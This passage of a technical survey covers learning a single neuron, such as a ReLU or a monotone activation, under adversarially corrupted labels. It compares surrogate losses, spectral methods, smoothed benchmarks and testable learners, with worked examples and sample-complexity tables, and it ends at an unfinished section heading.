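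The difficulty is how to weight the examples. Let h be a function of w·x, and move w in the direction of the average of y · h(w·x) · x, after removing the component along w. By the formula from Stein's lemma, the noiseless part of the labels moves w towards w* at a rate of

sin²θ · E[h(z) · T_{cos θ}σ′(z)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the corrupted part can oppose this by at most √OPT · ‖h‖ · sin θ, where ‖h‖ is the root mean square of h(z). This step uses independence, since E[h(w·x)²(v·x)²] then equals ‖h‖². The ratio of signal to noise is best when h is T_{cos θ}σ′, and the update helps as long as

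sin θ · ‖T_{cos θ}σ′‖ > √OPT.

The table compares three choices of h for an activation that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.001 around zero, so it is almost a halfspace. The angles compared are small but well above 0.001.

| Weight h | Update helps while | Squared distance from the target's output when OPT = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in GLMtron | sin θ > 2.5√OPT | 0.025 |
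| σ′, as in gradient descent | OPT < 0.00006, at any such angle | no guarantee |
| T_{cos θ}σ′ | sin θ > 8.9 · OPT | 0.003 |

The first choice gives error of order √OPT, and the third gives error of order OPT. Gradient descent does badly because it uses only the inputs inside the narrow ramp, and an adversary can outweigh those with little corruption.

The algorithm does not know θ, so it has to guess how much to smooth:

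1. It turns the labels into 0s and 1s by asking whether y exceeds a suitable threshold. Because σ is monotone, the result is a corrupted halfspace in the direction w*, and an existing robust algorithm finds a starting vector. A random start would be too far away.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the inputs, keeps their labels, and takes a gradient step. It then reduces 1 − ρ by a factor of (1 − 1/256)², which corresponds to reducing the angle by 1/256. Reducing the angle tenfold takes about 590 steps.
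3. It tests all the vectors visited and keeps the best.

When progress stops, the remaining error is of order OPT plus the part of σ in Hermite degrees above 1/θ². That part can be large for a general activation, since σ could be a high-degree Hermite polynomial. Zarifis and colleagues prove that for a monotone σ and small θ, this part is at most a constant times sin²θ · ‖T_{cos θ}σ′‖², which is of order OPT when progress stops. They approximate σ by a staircase and bound how much smoothing changes each step.

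If the slope of σ is at most b and the weight vectors have length at most W, the algorithm needs about d(bW)²/ε + d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also covers halfspaces and other activations with jumps, provided that E|σ(z)|^(2+ζ) is bounded for some ζ > 0; a bounded second moment is not enough, even when the labels are noiseless.

### When the activation is unknown

Without σ, the learner cannot calculate T_{cos θ}σ′. It could fit σ as it goes, as Isotron does, but a good fit to σ need not have a similar derivative. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, avoid fitting σ until the end. (A single-index model is a neuron with an unknown activation.)

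Their algorithm divides the values of w·x into narrow bands. In each band it averages y times the component of x perpendicular to w. With noiseless labels, Stein's lemma implies that every one of these averages points along v, the direction in which w should turn. The matrix

M = Σ P(band) · (band average)(band average)ᵀ

then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, close to sin²θ · ‖T_{cos θ}σ′‖², with eigenvector v. Corrupted labels add at most 2·OPT in any direction perpendicular to both w and w*. If sin θ · ‖T_{cos θ}σ′‖ is at least 40√OPT, the top eigenvector is within 45 degrees of v or −v.

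If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, so the algorithm chooses between them at random. A run needs only about log(L/ε) correct choices in a row, where L is the root mean square of σ′. This happens with probability polynomial in ε/L, so polynomially many runs are enough. Finally, the algorithm fits a monotone function to the labels for each candidate w and keeps the candidate and function with the smallest error.

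The guarantee is again C·OPT + ε with an absolute constant C. An earlier algorithm for inputs with bounded second moments achieved an error of order W√OPT. The algorithm with the better guarantee uses on the order of d²B¹²L⁸/ε¹⁰ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where B bounds |σ|. Even with B = L = 1, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁴ examples.

### The open question about log-concave inputs

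Both 2025 papers leave open whether their guarantees extend to all isotropic log-concave inputs. The present methods fail on the triangle. Suppose the labels are exactly ReLU(x₁) and the starting point is the correct answer, w = e₁. The average of y · x₂ is −0.144, so a method that moves w along such averages moves away from the target. The spectral algorithm also fails, because M has an eigenvalue of 0.25 in the direction e₂ even though w needs no correction.

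When the activation σ is known, replacing y with y − σ(w·x), as ordinary gradient descent does, fixes the first failure because the update is then zero at w = w* for any inputs. Away from w*, the proof still needs the other Gaussian identities, especially the bound on the Hermite tail. The learner can't make this replacement if it doesn't know σ.

According to the papers, the question was open even for a single halfspace or ReLU with an arbitrary threshold. The 2026 paper on affine halfspaces described earlier has since answered it for halfspaces. That result could help with the starting vector, but it does not replace the rest of the argument.

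Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, also assume Gaussian inputs but relax monotonicity. They study known activations such as GELU, which dips slightly below zero before it rises. An adversary may replace both the inputs and labels of a small constant fraction of the examples, and the remaining labels carry heavy-tailed noise. They show that the loss on clean data is convex within a distance of the target that does not depend on the dimension. A robust spectral method finds a starting point in that region, and robust gradient descent then reaches a distance of order s√q from w*, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and q is the corrupted fraction. The spectral step relies on a second-order version of Stein's lemma, so this proof does not extend directly to log-concave inputs either.

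### The three regimes compared

The table summarises polynomial-time guarantees for a single neuron without a bias. Hardness results for Gaussian inputs also apply to the middle column, because an algorithm for all well-behaved distributions must work for the Gaussian too.

| Labels and activation | Any bounded inputs | Well-behaved inputs | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, or with mean-zero noise; monotone Lipschitz activation | Small prediction error, even if σ is unknown | The same; with exact ReLU labels, gradient descent can also recover w* | The same; one run of gradient flow almost always recovers a ReLU |
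| Adversarial; monotone Lipschitz activation | Order W√OPT; strong evidence against C·OPT + ε when W may be large | C·OPT + ε if the slope on positive inputs is at least a > 0, with C depending on b/a | C·OPT + ε with an absolute constant C, even if σ is unknown |
| Adversarial; ReLU; goal OPT + ε | Strong evidence against | Strong evidence against | Strong evidence against; polynomial regression takes d^poly(1/ε) time |
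| Slightly noisy; cosine of high frequency | Hard if the lattice assumption holds | Hard if the lattice assumption holds | Hard if the lattice assumption holds |

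## Corrupted labels: requiring spread only in the target direction

When labels are corrupted, a learner can reach an error of C·OPT + ε for a ReLU on Gaussian inputs, but probably not on arbitrary inputs. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers showed that this error is achievable under much weaker assumptions than Gaussian inputs. The weakest condition concerns only the inputs that activate the best neuron.

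Let w* be the best neuron's weight vector, and let ξ = y − σ(w*·x) be that neuron's error on the label y. OPT is the average of ξ², without the factor ½.

### Where the square root comes from

The √OPT bound that Frei and colleagues proved in 2020 for gradient descent on a ReLU assumes the lower density bound and inputs of length at most B. With corrupted labels, the dot product ∇F(w)·(w − w*) contains the extra term

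−E[ξ · σ′(w·x) · (w − w*)·x].

If w is within distance 1 of w*, then (w − w*)·x is at most B, so this term is at most B√OPT in size. That bound does not shrink as w approaches w*, so progress is guaranteed only while the noiseless part of the dot product exceeds B√OPT. The resulting error is of order B√OPT/(α⁴β). For Gaussian inputs, B is about √d, so the bound also grows with the dimension.

A strictly increasing activation avoids the problem. If its slope is at least κ, then |(w − w*)·x| is at most 1/κ times the difference between the two neurons' outputs, so the noise term shrinks as the outputs get closer. Frei and colleagues prove a bound of C·OPT + ε for any bounded inputs, with C = 12/κ³ + 2 for activations whose slope never exceeds 1. For a leaky ReLU with κ = 0.1, C is about 12,000. For a sigmoid, κ is the smallest slope between −2B and 2B, roughly e^(−2B), so C is very large unless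 the inputs have small norm.

They were unsure whether the √OPT bound for the ReLU came from their analysis or from the shape of the loss. For isotropic inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the noise term by √OPT · ‖w − w*‖, which shrinks as w approaches w*. The noiseless part is at least proportional to ‖w − w*‖², so w should keep approaching w* until the distance is of order √OPT, giving an error of order OPT.

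*Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient descent on a regularised square loss reaches error C·OPT + ε for a ReLU on well-behaved inputs. Essentially every point where the gradient vanishes is nearly optimal. For log-concave inputs, the method needs about d examples times a power of log(1/ε). The paper also gives the first polynomial-time guarantee of this kind for the sigmoid, which was missing even for Gaussian inputs.

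### A convex loss with nearly the right minimum

By then, a different loss had already produced a constant factor. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, minimise the convex surrogate

L(w) = E[∫ (σ(r) − y) dr from 0 to w·x].

For a ReLU the integral is ½·max(0, w·x)² − y·(w·x). This is the loss that GLMtron implicitly minimises, and its gradient is

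∇L(w) = E[σ(w·x)x] − E[yx].

The first term is the neuron's vector of Chow parameters, which are the averages of its output times each input coordinate. Minimising L means finding a neuron whose Chow parameters match those of the labels.

When the inputs are isotropic, corruption changes the vector E[yx] by at most √OPT. If the inputs are also log-concave, L is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least a fixed positive amount in every direction at every w. Two neurons with similar Chow parameters then have similar weights, so the minimiser of L lies within order √OPT of w*. The algorithm uses about d/ε² examples. The best earlier guarantee, of order OPT^(2/3), came from a reduction to halfspaces. That reduction loses accuracy because corruption can slightly change every label of a neuron, whereas a halfspace with error OPT has wrong labels on only a fraction OPT of examples.

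### The inputs that activate the target

Wang and colleagues use the same surrogate but make only two assumptions about the inputs. One is a polynomial tail: P(|u·x| ≥ r) ≤ A/r^k for every unit vector u and every r ≥ 1, with k greater than 4. The other is the margin-like condition

E[xxᵀ · 1{w*·x ≥ γ‖w*‖}] ⪰ λI,

with γ and λ between 0 and 1. The symbol ⪰ means that

E[(u·x)² · 1{w*·x ≥ γ‖w*‖}] ≥ λ for every unit vector u.

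The inputs on which the target is active by a margin of at least γ must have a mean square of at least λ in every direction, where the mean is taken over all the data and the other inputs count as zero. For Gaussian inputs, λ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds γ, which is 0.309 for γ = ½ and 0.159 for γ = 1.

The condition is closely related to the curvature of the surrogate L, whose Hessian at w for a ReLU is E[xxᵀ · 1{w·x > 0}]. Strong convexity requires a lower bound on this matrix at every w, so the 2020 proof requires the data to spread out within every halfspace. The new condition imposes almost the same requirement, but only at w*. The margin γ keeps the curvature from disappearing as soon as w moves away from w*.

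Wang and colleagues object that earlier anti-concentration conditions exclude data in a lower-dimensional subspace. Taken literally, their own condition also excludes such data, because a vector u orthogonal to the subspace gives λ = 0. Working inside the subspace avoids this problem, as it does for other conditions.

The activation may be any non-decreasing function with σ(0) = 0 whose slope is at most b everywhere and at least a > 0 for positive z. That includes the ReLU and leaky ReLU but not the sigmoid. The method also works for GELU and Swish, which are non-monotone, if the learner replaces all negative outputs and labels with zero. This replacement never moves a label farther from the target's output.

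A 2022 condition by Karmakar and Mukherjee looks similar but sets the margin to twice the largest label error, so a single huge error can leave no inputs beyond the margin. The error guarantee also depends on the largest label error instead of OPT.

### The sharpness inequality

Suppose first that the labels are exact, and take a ReLU with ‖w*‖ = 1 and ‖w‖ ≤ 2. The gradient of the surrogate satisfies

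∇L(w)·(w − w*) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) · (w − w*)·x].

As with the square loss, no input contributes a negative amount. But without the factor σ′(w·x), inputs on which only the target is active also contribute.

The proof keeps the inputs with w*·x ≥ γ and sorts them by the value of w·x, using a cutoff r₀ ≥ 1:

- If w·x > 0, both neurons are active, and the input contributes exactly ((w − w*)·x)².
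- If w·x lies between −2r₀ and 0, the candidate outputs zero, and the input contributes w*·x times |(w − w*)·x|. The second factor equals w*·x + |w·x|, which is at most 3r₀/γ times w*·x because w*·x is at least γ. The contribution is therefore at least γ/(3r₀) times ((w − w*)·x)².
- If w·x is below −2r₀, the proof counts the contribution as zero.

Without the last group, the sum would be at least (γ/(3r₀)) · λ‖w − w*‖². The tail bound limits what the last group can remove. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of ((w − w*)·x)² over these inputs is at most

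‖w − w*‖² · √(m₄ · P(w·x ≤ −2r₀)),

where m₄ bounds the fourth moment of u·x for every unit vector u. If r₀ is large enough, this is at most half of λ‖w − w*‖², which leaves

∇L(w)·(w − w*) ≥ μ‖w − w*‖², with μ = γλ/(6r₀).

Wang and colleagues call this property sharpness, after a concept in optimisation theory. Sharpness is a condition on each w paired with w*, whereas strong convexity is a condition on every pair of weight vectors. For other activations, μ has an extra factor of a. With fixed tail constants, r₀ can be of order 1/λ, so μ is at least of order aγλ².

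For Gaussian inputs, γ = ½ and r₀ = 2.42 give μ = 0.011. The true value is ½.

### Why the error is a multiple of OPT

Corrupted labels subtract E[ξx] from the gradient. For isotropic inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again limits the damage:

∇L(w)·(w − w*) ≥ μ‖w − w*‖² − √OPT · ‖w − w*‖.

The right side is positive as long as w is farther than √OPT/μ from w*. Inside that radius, the gradient may point anywhere. Two ReLU outputs differ by at most |(w − w*)·x|, so an error of at most

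(1 + 1/μ)² · OPT

is guaranteed at that distance. With the true μ of ½ for Gaussian inputs, the factor is 9. With the value from the proof it is about 9,000.

The surrogate can miss the best neuron. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are ReLU(x₁) when x₁ ≥ 0 but 0.1·x₂ when x₁ < 0. The neuron with w* = e₁ has an error of 0.005, all of it from inputs on which the neuron is inactive. The corrupted labels still contribute to E[yx] and move the surrogate's minimum to e₁ + 0.1·e₂, where the error is 0.0096, almost twice as large. The non-convex square loss does have a stationary point at e₁, because its gradient leaves out inputs on which the neuron is inactive.

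Only systematic errors have this effect. Any random part of ξ with mean zero at every input drops out of E[ξx]. That part adds to the final error once, and the factor (1 + 1/μ)² multiplies only the remainder.

A learner can get closer to OPT if it is allowed to output something other than a neuron. For sub-Gaussian inputs, the 2020 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues reaches (1 + η)·OPT + ε for any fixed η > 0. The learner first uses the surrogate to find a good w, then treats three regions separately. Where w·x is well above zero, the best neuron is almost always linear, so the learner fits a linear function. Where w·x is well below zero, it outputs 0. In between, it fits a polynomial of degree about 1/η³. The running time includes d to the power 1/η³, which is d⁸ for η = ½ and d¹⁰⁰⁰ for η = 0.1.

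### How many examples

Wang and colleagues start at w = 0, clip the labels, and take gradient steps on the surrogate, using a fresh batch of examples for each step. In a simplified version of the theorem, each step multiplies the squared distance to w* by at most 1 − μ²/256 until it is of order (OPT + ε)/μ². The number of steps therefore grows only like log(1/ε).

Because the gradient becomes less noisy as w improves, a batch of a few times d examples is enough when the tails are light, where the multiple depends on μ. Finding the surrogate's exact minimum would take many more examples without improving the guarantee, since the minimum may be a distance of order √OPT from w*.

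The batch size grows like d·r², where r is the radius beyond which inputs contribute at most about ε to the fourth moment. With sub-exponential tails, r is of order log(1/ε), so the total is d times a power of log(1/ε). With tails A/r^k, the contribution beyond r is of order r^(4−k), which gives r of order (1/ε)^(1/(k−4)) and a total of about

d · (1/ε)^(2/(k−4)).

| Tail | Examples | Factor multiplying d at ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 |
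|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r⁵ | d/ε² | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1/r⁶ | d/ε | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/r⁸ | d/√ε | 10 | 100 |
| 1/r¹² | d/ε^(1/4) | 3.2 | 10 |

The factors leave out logarithms and constants. As k approaches 4, the exponent grows without limit, although the problem does not obviously become harder. A method that estimated the gradient more robustly than by averaging might need fewer examples.

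The next table compares the four guarantees for a ReLU.

| Result | Inputs | Loss | Error | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues, 2020 | Bounded, with the lower density bound | Square loss | Order √OPT, plus ε | Order 1/ε⁴, with factors that depend on B |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | Isotropic log-concave | Surrogate | C·OPT + ε | d/ε² |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | Well-behaved, with exponential tails | Regularised square loss | C·OPT + ε | d · polylog(1/ε) for log-concave inputs |
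| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Margin-like condition, with tails lighter than 1/r⁴ | Surrogate | C·OPT + ε | d · polylog(1/ε), or d(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)) |

### What the paper proves about the cube

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the theorem covers discrete distributions such as the uniform distribution over the cube, and they repeat this in the published conference version. For the uniform distribution over the corners {−1, 1}^d, whether the theorem applies depends on the target.

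If w* = e₁, the target is active on the half of the corners where x₁ = 1. The other coordinates still vary freely there, so the condition holds with γ = 1 and λ = ½. If w* = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, the target is active only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The direction u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 then gives u·x = 0 on every active input, so λ = 0 for any γ.

The discrete examples in the appendix of qualifying distributions are Gaussians restricted to a grid and the uniform distribution on {−1, 0, 1}^d. Both follow from a proposition about symmetric distributions with independent, identically distributed coordinates, which requires E[x_i⁴] to exceed (E[x_i²])² by a constant factor, so x_i² has to vary. The two quantities are 2/3 and 4/9 on {−1, 0, 1}, but both are 1 on {−1, 1}, so the proposition does not apply there. Allowing zeros makes the condition hold for the target (e₁ − e₂)/√2, with γ = 0.707 and λ = 1/9 on {−1,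 0, 1}^d.

The bad targets on the cube are rare. For λ to be zero at every γ, some unit vector u must satisfy (u·x)(v·x) = 0 at every corner, where v is the target's direction. Such a u is orthogonal to v, so the average of (u·x)²(v·x)² is 1 − 2Σu_i²v_i². The average is zero only if v has exactly two nonzero coordinates, equal in absolute value. Targets close to these have weak guarantees. If we add a small component s along e₃ to (e₁ − e₂)/√2, the condition holds only for γ up to about s, and the guaranteed factor in front of OPT grows like 1/s².

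The appendix also proves that well-behaved distributions satisfy the condition. If every planar density is at least L on the square where both coordinates are at most R in absolute value, the condition holds with γ = R/2 and λ = LR⁴/16. The proof checks only directions parallel and perpendicular to the target. Integrating over the part of the square where the coordinate along the target exceeds R/2 covers all directions and improves λ to LR⁴/3.

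### Symmetric inputs do not need the condition

On the cube, the condition can fail while the algorithm still works. Suppose x and −x are equally likely, as they are for the cube and for all the discrete examples in the appendix. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, pairing each input with its opposite gives

E[ReLU(w·x)x] = ½E[(w·x)x] = ½w

for isotropic inputs. With exact labels, the gradient of the surrogate is therefore ½(w − w*), so μ is exactly ½ for every target, including (e₁ − e₂)/√2. With corrupted labels, the minimum is at 2E[yx], and its error is at most 9·OPT. A learner can fit an ordinary linear regression to the labels and double the weights. No slab bound, density bound or margin is necessary, although the number of examples still depends on the tails.

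The proof of sharpness misses this because it counts only inputs where the target is clearly active. For the target (e₁ − e₂)/√2, the corners with x₁ = x₂ also help rule out wrong candidates, because the target outputs zero there while a wrong candidate may be active. For other activations in the class, the same pairing gives μ ≥ a/2.

The argument does not help with halfspaces because the sign function already satisfies sign(−z) = −sign(z), so pairing x with −x adds nothing. Learning halfspaces on the cube requires a different method, and *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) addresses that problem.

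The margin-like condition is more useful when the inputs are asymmetric. Suppose the coordinates are independent, each equal to 2 with probability 1/5 and −½ otherwise. These inputs are isotropic but have no density, and 68% of them lie on the hyperplane x₁ = x₂. For the target e₁, the condition holds with γ = 1 and λ = 0.2, so the theorem applies.

Without symmetry or the condition, the surrogate can do badly. In the following example, the target is again e₁:

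| Input | Share of the data | Target's output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 50% | 0 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The target's error is 0.00005. The only input that activates it is (1, 0), so u = e₂ gives λ = 0. The small label errors at (−1, 1) push the second weight up, and only the 1% of data at (0, 1) pushes it back down. The surrogate's minimum is at about (0.99, 0.5), where the error is 0.0026, or 52 times the target's. If the share at (0, 1) and the label error are both q instead of 0.01, the ratio is roughly 1/(2q), so no constant C bounds the ratio for every q.

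### A condition on an unknown vector

The condition depends on w*, which the learner does not know and which depends on the labels. Two data sets with the same inputs can therefore differ in whether they satisfy the condition, so it is not purely an assumption about the marginal. Relying on it before seeing any labels would require verifying it for every possible target, as the appendix does for its examples. This removes part of its advantage over conditions that hold in every direction, but a few bad directions, like those on the cube, still do not affect a learner whose target lies elsewhere.

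After training, the objection is less serious. The expression

E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) · (w − w*)·x]

does not change if we swap w and w*. The sharpness inequality therefore also follows if the condition holds at the learner's output ŵ instead of at w*, as long as w* is at most twice as long as ŵ. The learner can estimate λ at ŵ by taking the examples with ŵ·x ≥ γ‖ŵ‖ and finding the direction in which they vary least. If that λ is large and ŵ nearly minimises the surrogate, ŵ must be within order √OPT/μ of the best neuron. In the example with three inputs, λ at the output is at most 0.01, which would warn the learner. The tail bound is harder to check, because a sample may contain none of the rare, very large inputs.

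### Shifted inputs and later work

*Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* extends the result to a learner trained on data from one distribution p₀ but tested on another. The learner aims to minimise the worst case, over distributions p, of the average squared error under p minus ν times the χ² divergence of p from p₀. This divergence is the average of (p/p₀ − 1)² under p₀. A larger ν makes large shifts less important.

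The margin-like condition now concerns the worst-case distribution for the best w*, which is also unknown. When ν is large enough, this distribution has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each example by

1 + (ℓ − E[ℓ])/(2ν),

where ℓ is the squared error of w* on that example and E averages over p₀. If ν is at least E[ℓ], no example loses more than half its weight. So if p₀ satisfies the condition at w* with some λ, the worst-case distribution satisfies it with at least λ/2. The tail bound does not carry over as easily, because the examples with the largest errors gain weight.

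With about d/ε² examples, the algorithm finds a w whose squared distance to w* is at most C·OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of w* under the worst-case distribution. The activation must also be convex. For a ReLU with exact labels and Gaussian inputs, w* has no error on any example, so the worst-case distribution is p₀ itself, and older algorithms already find w*. The paper, however, describes its result as new even in this case.

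Much of the later work has changed the problem instead of weakening the input condition further. The 2025 algorithms for monotone activations and the method of Das and colleagues all need Gaussian inputs. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) considers a learner that can make queries.

*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) studies sums of ReLUs with positive output weights instead of a single neuron. Like the guarantee for the single-neuron surrogate, its guarantee multiplies only the systematic part of the error by a factor. Here the factor depends on the network's width and the desired accuracy. The proof uses Hermite polynomials, and the paper lists non-Gaussian inputs as a direction for future work.

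## Adding noise to the inputs, or testing them, in place of an assumption

The density and tail conditions describe a distribution that the learner observes only through a sample. Two lines of research avoid assuming some of these conditions. One adds Gaussian noise, either to the learner's data or to the inputs of the classifiers against which its error is compared. The other lets the learner test its data and return no answer if the data look unsuitable.

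### What noise supplies

If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction to each input, the density of v·x becomes an average of Gaussian densities with standard deviation σ. It therefore cannot exceed 1/(σ√(2π)), whatever the original distribution. For σ = 0.1, this gives U = 3.99. The resulting slab bound holds even if all the data originally lay on one hyperplane, but it is informative only for slabs thinner than the noise. A slab of half-width 0.1 around that hyperplane would still contain 68% of the data.

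Adding noise does not supply the other two conditions, because heavy tails stay heavy and empty regions stay almost empty. For the uniform distribution on the annulus between the circles of radius 1 and 2, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the density at the origin from zero to only 2 × 10⁻²³.

Klivans and Meka, in *Moment-Matching Polynomials*, assume that the inputs already contain noise, such as measurement error, when the learner receives them. The labels may depend on the noisy inputs in any way. If the original inputs have sub-exponential tails, the algorithm reaches error OPT + ε for any function of a fixed number of halfspaces, in time polynomial in d when σ and ε are also fixed. Even for sub-Gaussian inputs, the exponent of d contains the factor 1/(σε)⁴, which is 10⁸ when σ and ε are both 0.1.

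A learner cannot get the same benefit by adding noise to examples that are already labeled, because the noise would move some inputs across the target's boundary without changing their labels.

### Competing with a robust classifier

*Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, leaves the data alone and adds the noise to the benchmark. The learner must reach an error of at most opt_σ + ε, where

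opt_σ = min over f in the class of P(f(x + σz) ≠ y)

and z is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. The learner trains on ordinary examples and has to predict well on ordinary inputs. Only its competitors have to predict from blurred ones. With σ = 0 this is agnostic learning.

For example, suppose the data lie on a line, half at 0.01 with label +1 and half at −0.01 with label −1. A threshold at zero makes no errors, so OPT = 0. But noise with σ = 0.1 moves 46% of the inputs to the wrong side, and opt_σ is 0.46. If the two groups lie at 1 and −1 instead, opt_σ is practically zero.

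A hyperplane that contains many data points is not always a problem for this benchmark. Half the corners of the cube lie on the boundary of the halfspace with weights (e₁ − e₂)/√2, but the nearest other corners are √2 away. Moving the threshold to the middle of that gap changes no corner's label and leaves every corner at least 0.7 from the boundary, which is seven times σ when σ = 0.1.

When the inputs do satisfy a slab bound, the benchmark is close to the usual one. Noise changes a halfspace's output with probability at most about 1.6Uσ, as explained earlier, so

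opt_σ ≤ OPT + 1.6Uσ.

For Gaussian inputs and σ = 0.1, the extra term is 0.064. A margin also keeps this term small. If every input lies at least 3σ from the best halfspace's boundary, noise changes at most 0.13% of that halfspace's outputs. The learner does not need to know whether either condition holds.

### Why a tail condition remains

For a halfspace with a weight vector of length 1, the average output over the noise is

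F(x) = 2Φ(w·x/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. (With a threshold, the curve shifts.) This is a smooth S-shaped curve however rough the data are. For a label y of ±1, |F(x) − y| is exactly twice the probability that the blurred halfspace mislabels x. For the best halfspace, then, E|F(x) − y| = 2·opt_σ.

Suppose some polynomial of degree k differs from F by at most ε on average. The learner finds the degree-k polynomial p that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over a sample, which it can do with a linear program. Apart from sampling error, the minimum is at most 2·opt_σ + ε. Predicting +1 when p(x) exceeds a suitable threshold between −1 and 1 then gives an error of at most half that, or opt_σ + ε/2.

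Such a polynomial exists because the blurred classifier averages f over a Gaussian centred at x. The input x enters only through the Gaussian density, an exponential function that a Taylor polynomial approximates well. For inputs of length at most R, the required degree grows like (R/σ)², with further factors that depend on the desired accuracy.

The method needs a tail condition because a polynomial that fits well on a bounded region usually grows quickly outside it, so a few distant inputs can make its average error large. Chandrasekaran and colleagues require tails slightly lighter than exponential, of the form 2e^(−(t/λ)^(1+a)) for some a > 0. Their theorem covers any classifier that depends on only k directions, if its boundary has limited area when weighted by the Gaussian density. The number of examples is d raised to a power that is polynomial in k, 1/σ, 1/ε and that area.

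If all inputs have length at most 1, the learner can first project the data onto a random subspace of lower dimension, so the number of examples no longer depends on d. This also gives a faster agnostic algorithm for learning intersections of k halfspaces with a margin. The best earlier algorithm took time exponential in a power of k, while the new exponent grows only like a power of log k.

Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, remove the limit on the boundary's area and allow exponential tails. They also reduce the dependence on accuracy, from a power of 1/ε in the exponent to a power of log(1/ε), when tails are lighter than exponential. With exponential tails the exponent is itself exponential in k·log(1/ε)/σ, up to logarithmic factors. Their approach extends to distributions that satisfy Carleman's condition,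 which for a single variable X is

Σ 1/(E[X^(2j)])^(1/(2j)) = ∞, summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

In other words, the moments must not grow too quickly. A Student-t distribution does not qualify, because its high moments are infinite.

Adding noise to the input changes the output of a ReLU with a weight vector of length 1 by at most σ|g|, where g is a standard normal variable, so the smoothed neuron stays close to the original without a slab bound. Koehler and Wu use polynomial approximation to learn averages of ReLU or sigmoid neurons of this kind to within ε of the best square loss. As with classifiers, the exponent of d grows as ε shrinks.

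### How hard instances escape

The bounded version of the theorem applies to the distributions used to prove the hardness results, if we scale their inputs to length at most 1. It does not contradict those results, because the classifiers hidden in the data are extremely sensitive to noise.

In the earlier parity example, the sum s of the 100 secret coordinates nearly always lies between −40 and 40. A polynomial of degree 40 in s can alternate between 1 and −1 at the 41 even numbers in that range. If the input contains all products of up to 40 coordinates, the sign of this polynomial is a halfspace over those products, and it computes the parity whenever s is in that range.

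A polynomial that alternates so often grows very quickly outside the range, reaching 2.2 × 10¹² at s = 42. The products are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, so the length of the weight vector w equals the standard deviation of w·x, which is above 10¹¹. Even before the scaling, noise with σ = 0.1 in every coordinate shifts w·x by more than 10¹⁰ in average magnitude, whereas the polynomial is ±1 on almost every input. The blurred halfspace is therefore about as accurate as a coin toss, and the learner doesn't have to compete with the original one. If σ were small enough to preserve the parity, the theorem's running time would be too long to be practical.

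### How much time smoothing saves

For one halfspace and sub-Gaussian inputs, the best known running time is d to the power (1/σ²)·log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, prove that statistical query algorithms cannot do much better, even on Gaussian inputs. When σ is at least ε, the exponent must be at least of order 1/σ² + log(1/ε).

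Smoothing thus gives polynomial time only for a fixed amount of noise. It also gives no faster way to reach OPT + ε when a slab bound holds. Making 1.6Uσ as small as ε requires σ of order ε/U, which makes the exponent of order U²/ε², up to logarithms. For Gaussian inputs, this matches the known SQ lower bound for learning without smoothing. The algorithms for well-behaved inputs are much faster, but they guarantee only C·OPT + ε.

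### A learner that may refuse

We can't tell from an agnostic learner's error alone whether it has succeeded. If its output is wrong on 10% of fresh examples, the best halfspace might be wrong on 9% or on 1%. A theorem guarantees success only if its assumption about the inputs is true.

In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore allow the learner to reject the data. A testable learner must satisfy two requirements, each with high probability:

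- If it outputs a classifier, the error is at most OPT + ε, whatever the input distribution.
- If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, it does not reject.

The learner may accept data that violate the assumption, as long as its output is good. It needs this freedom because no finite sample can confirm that inputs are Gaussian. Suppose someone draws ten billion points from a Gaussian, keeps the list secret, and gives the learner 10,000 points chosen from it at random with replacement. With probability about 99.5%, no point appears twice, and the sample looks exactly like a Gaussian one. But the distribution over the list has no density, so no finite U exists.

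### Why searching for a crowded slab fails

One could try to test anti-concentration by looking for a direction in which a thin slab holds too many of the sample points. A small sample always fails this test, because any d − 1 points in d dimensions lie on some hyperplane through the origin. With 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, for example, some hyperplane contains at least 499 of them, almost half.

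More data solves that problem. About d/ε² examples, up to a constant factor, are enough to estimate the mass of every slab to within ε. The learner must then find the worst slab. In 100 dimensions, it would need to try at least 10⁹⁹ directions to come within 0.1 radians of every direction. Finding the worst slab is NP-hard for arbitrary points, so no algorithm is likely to avoid such a search.

Trying random directions doesn't help much either, because the corners of a high-dimensional cube look almost Gaussian along most directions, and a random search would almost never come close to e₁ − e₂.

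### Matching moments

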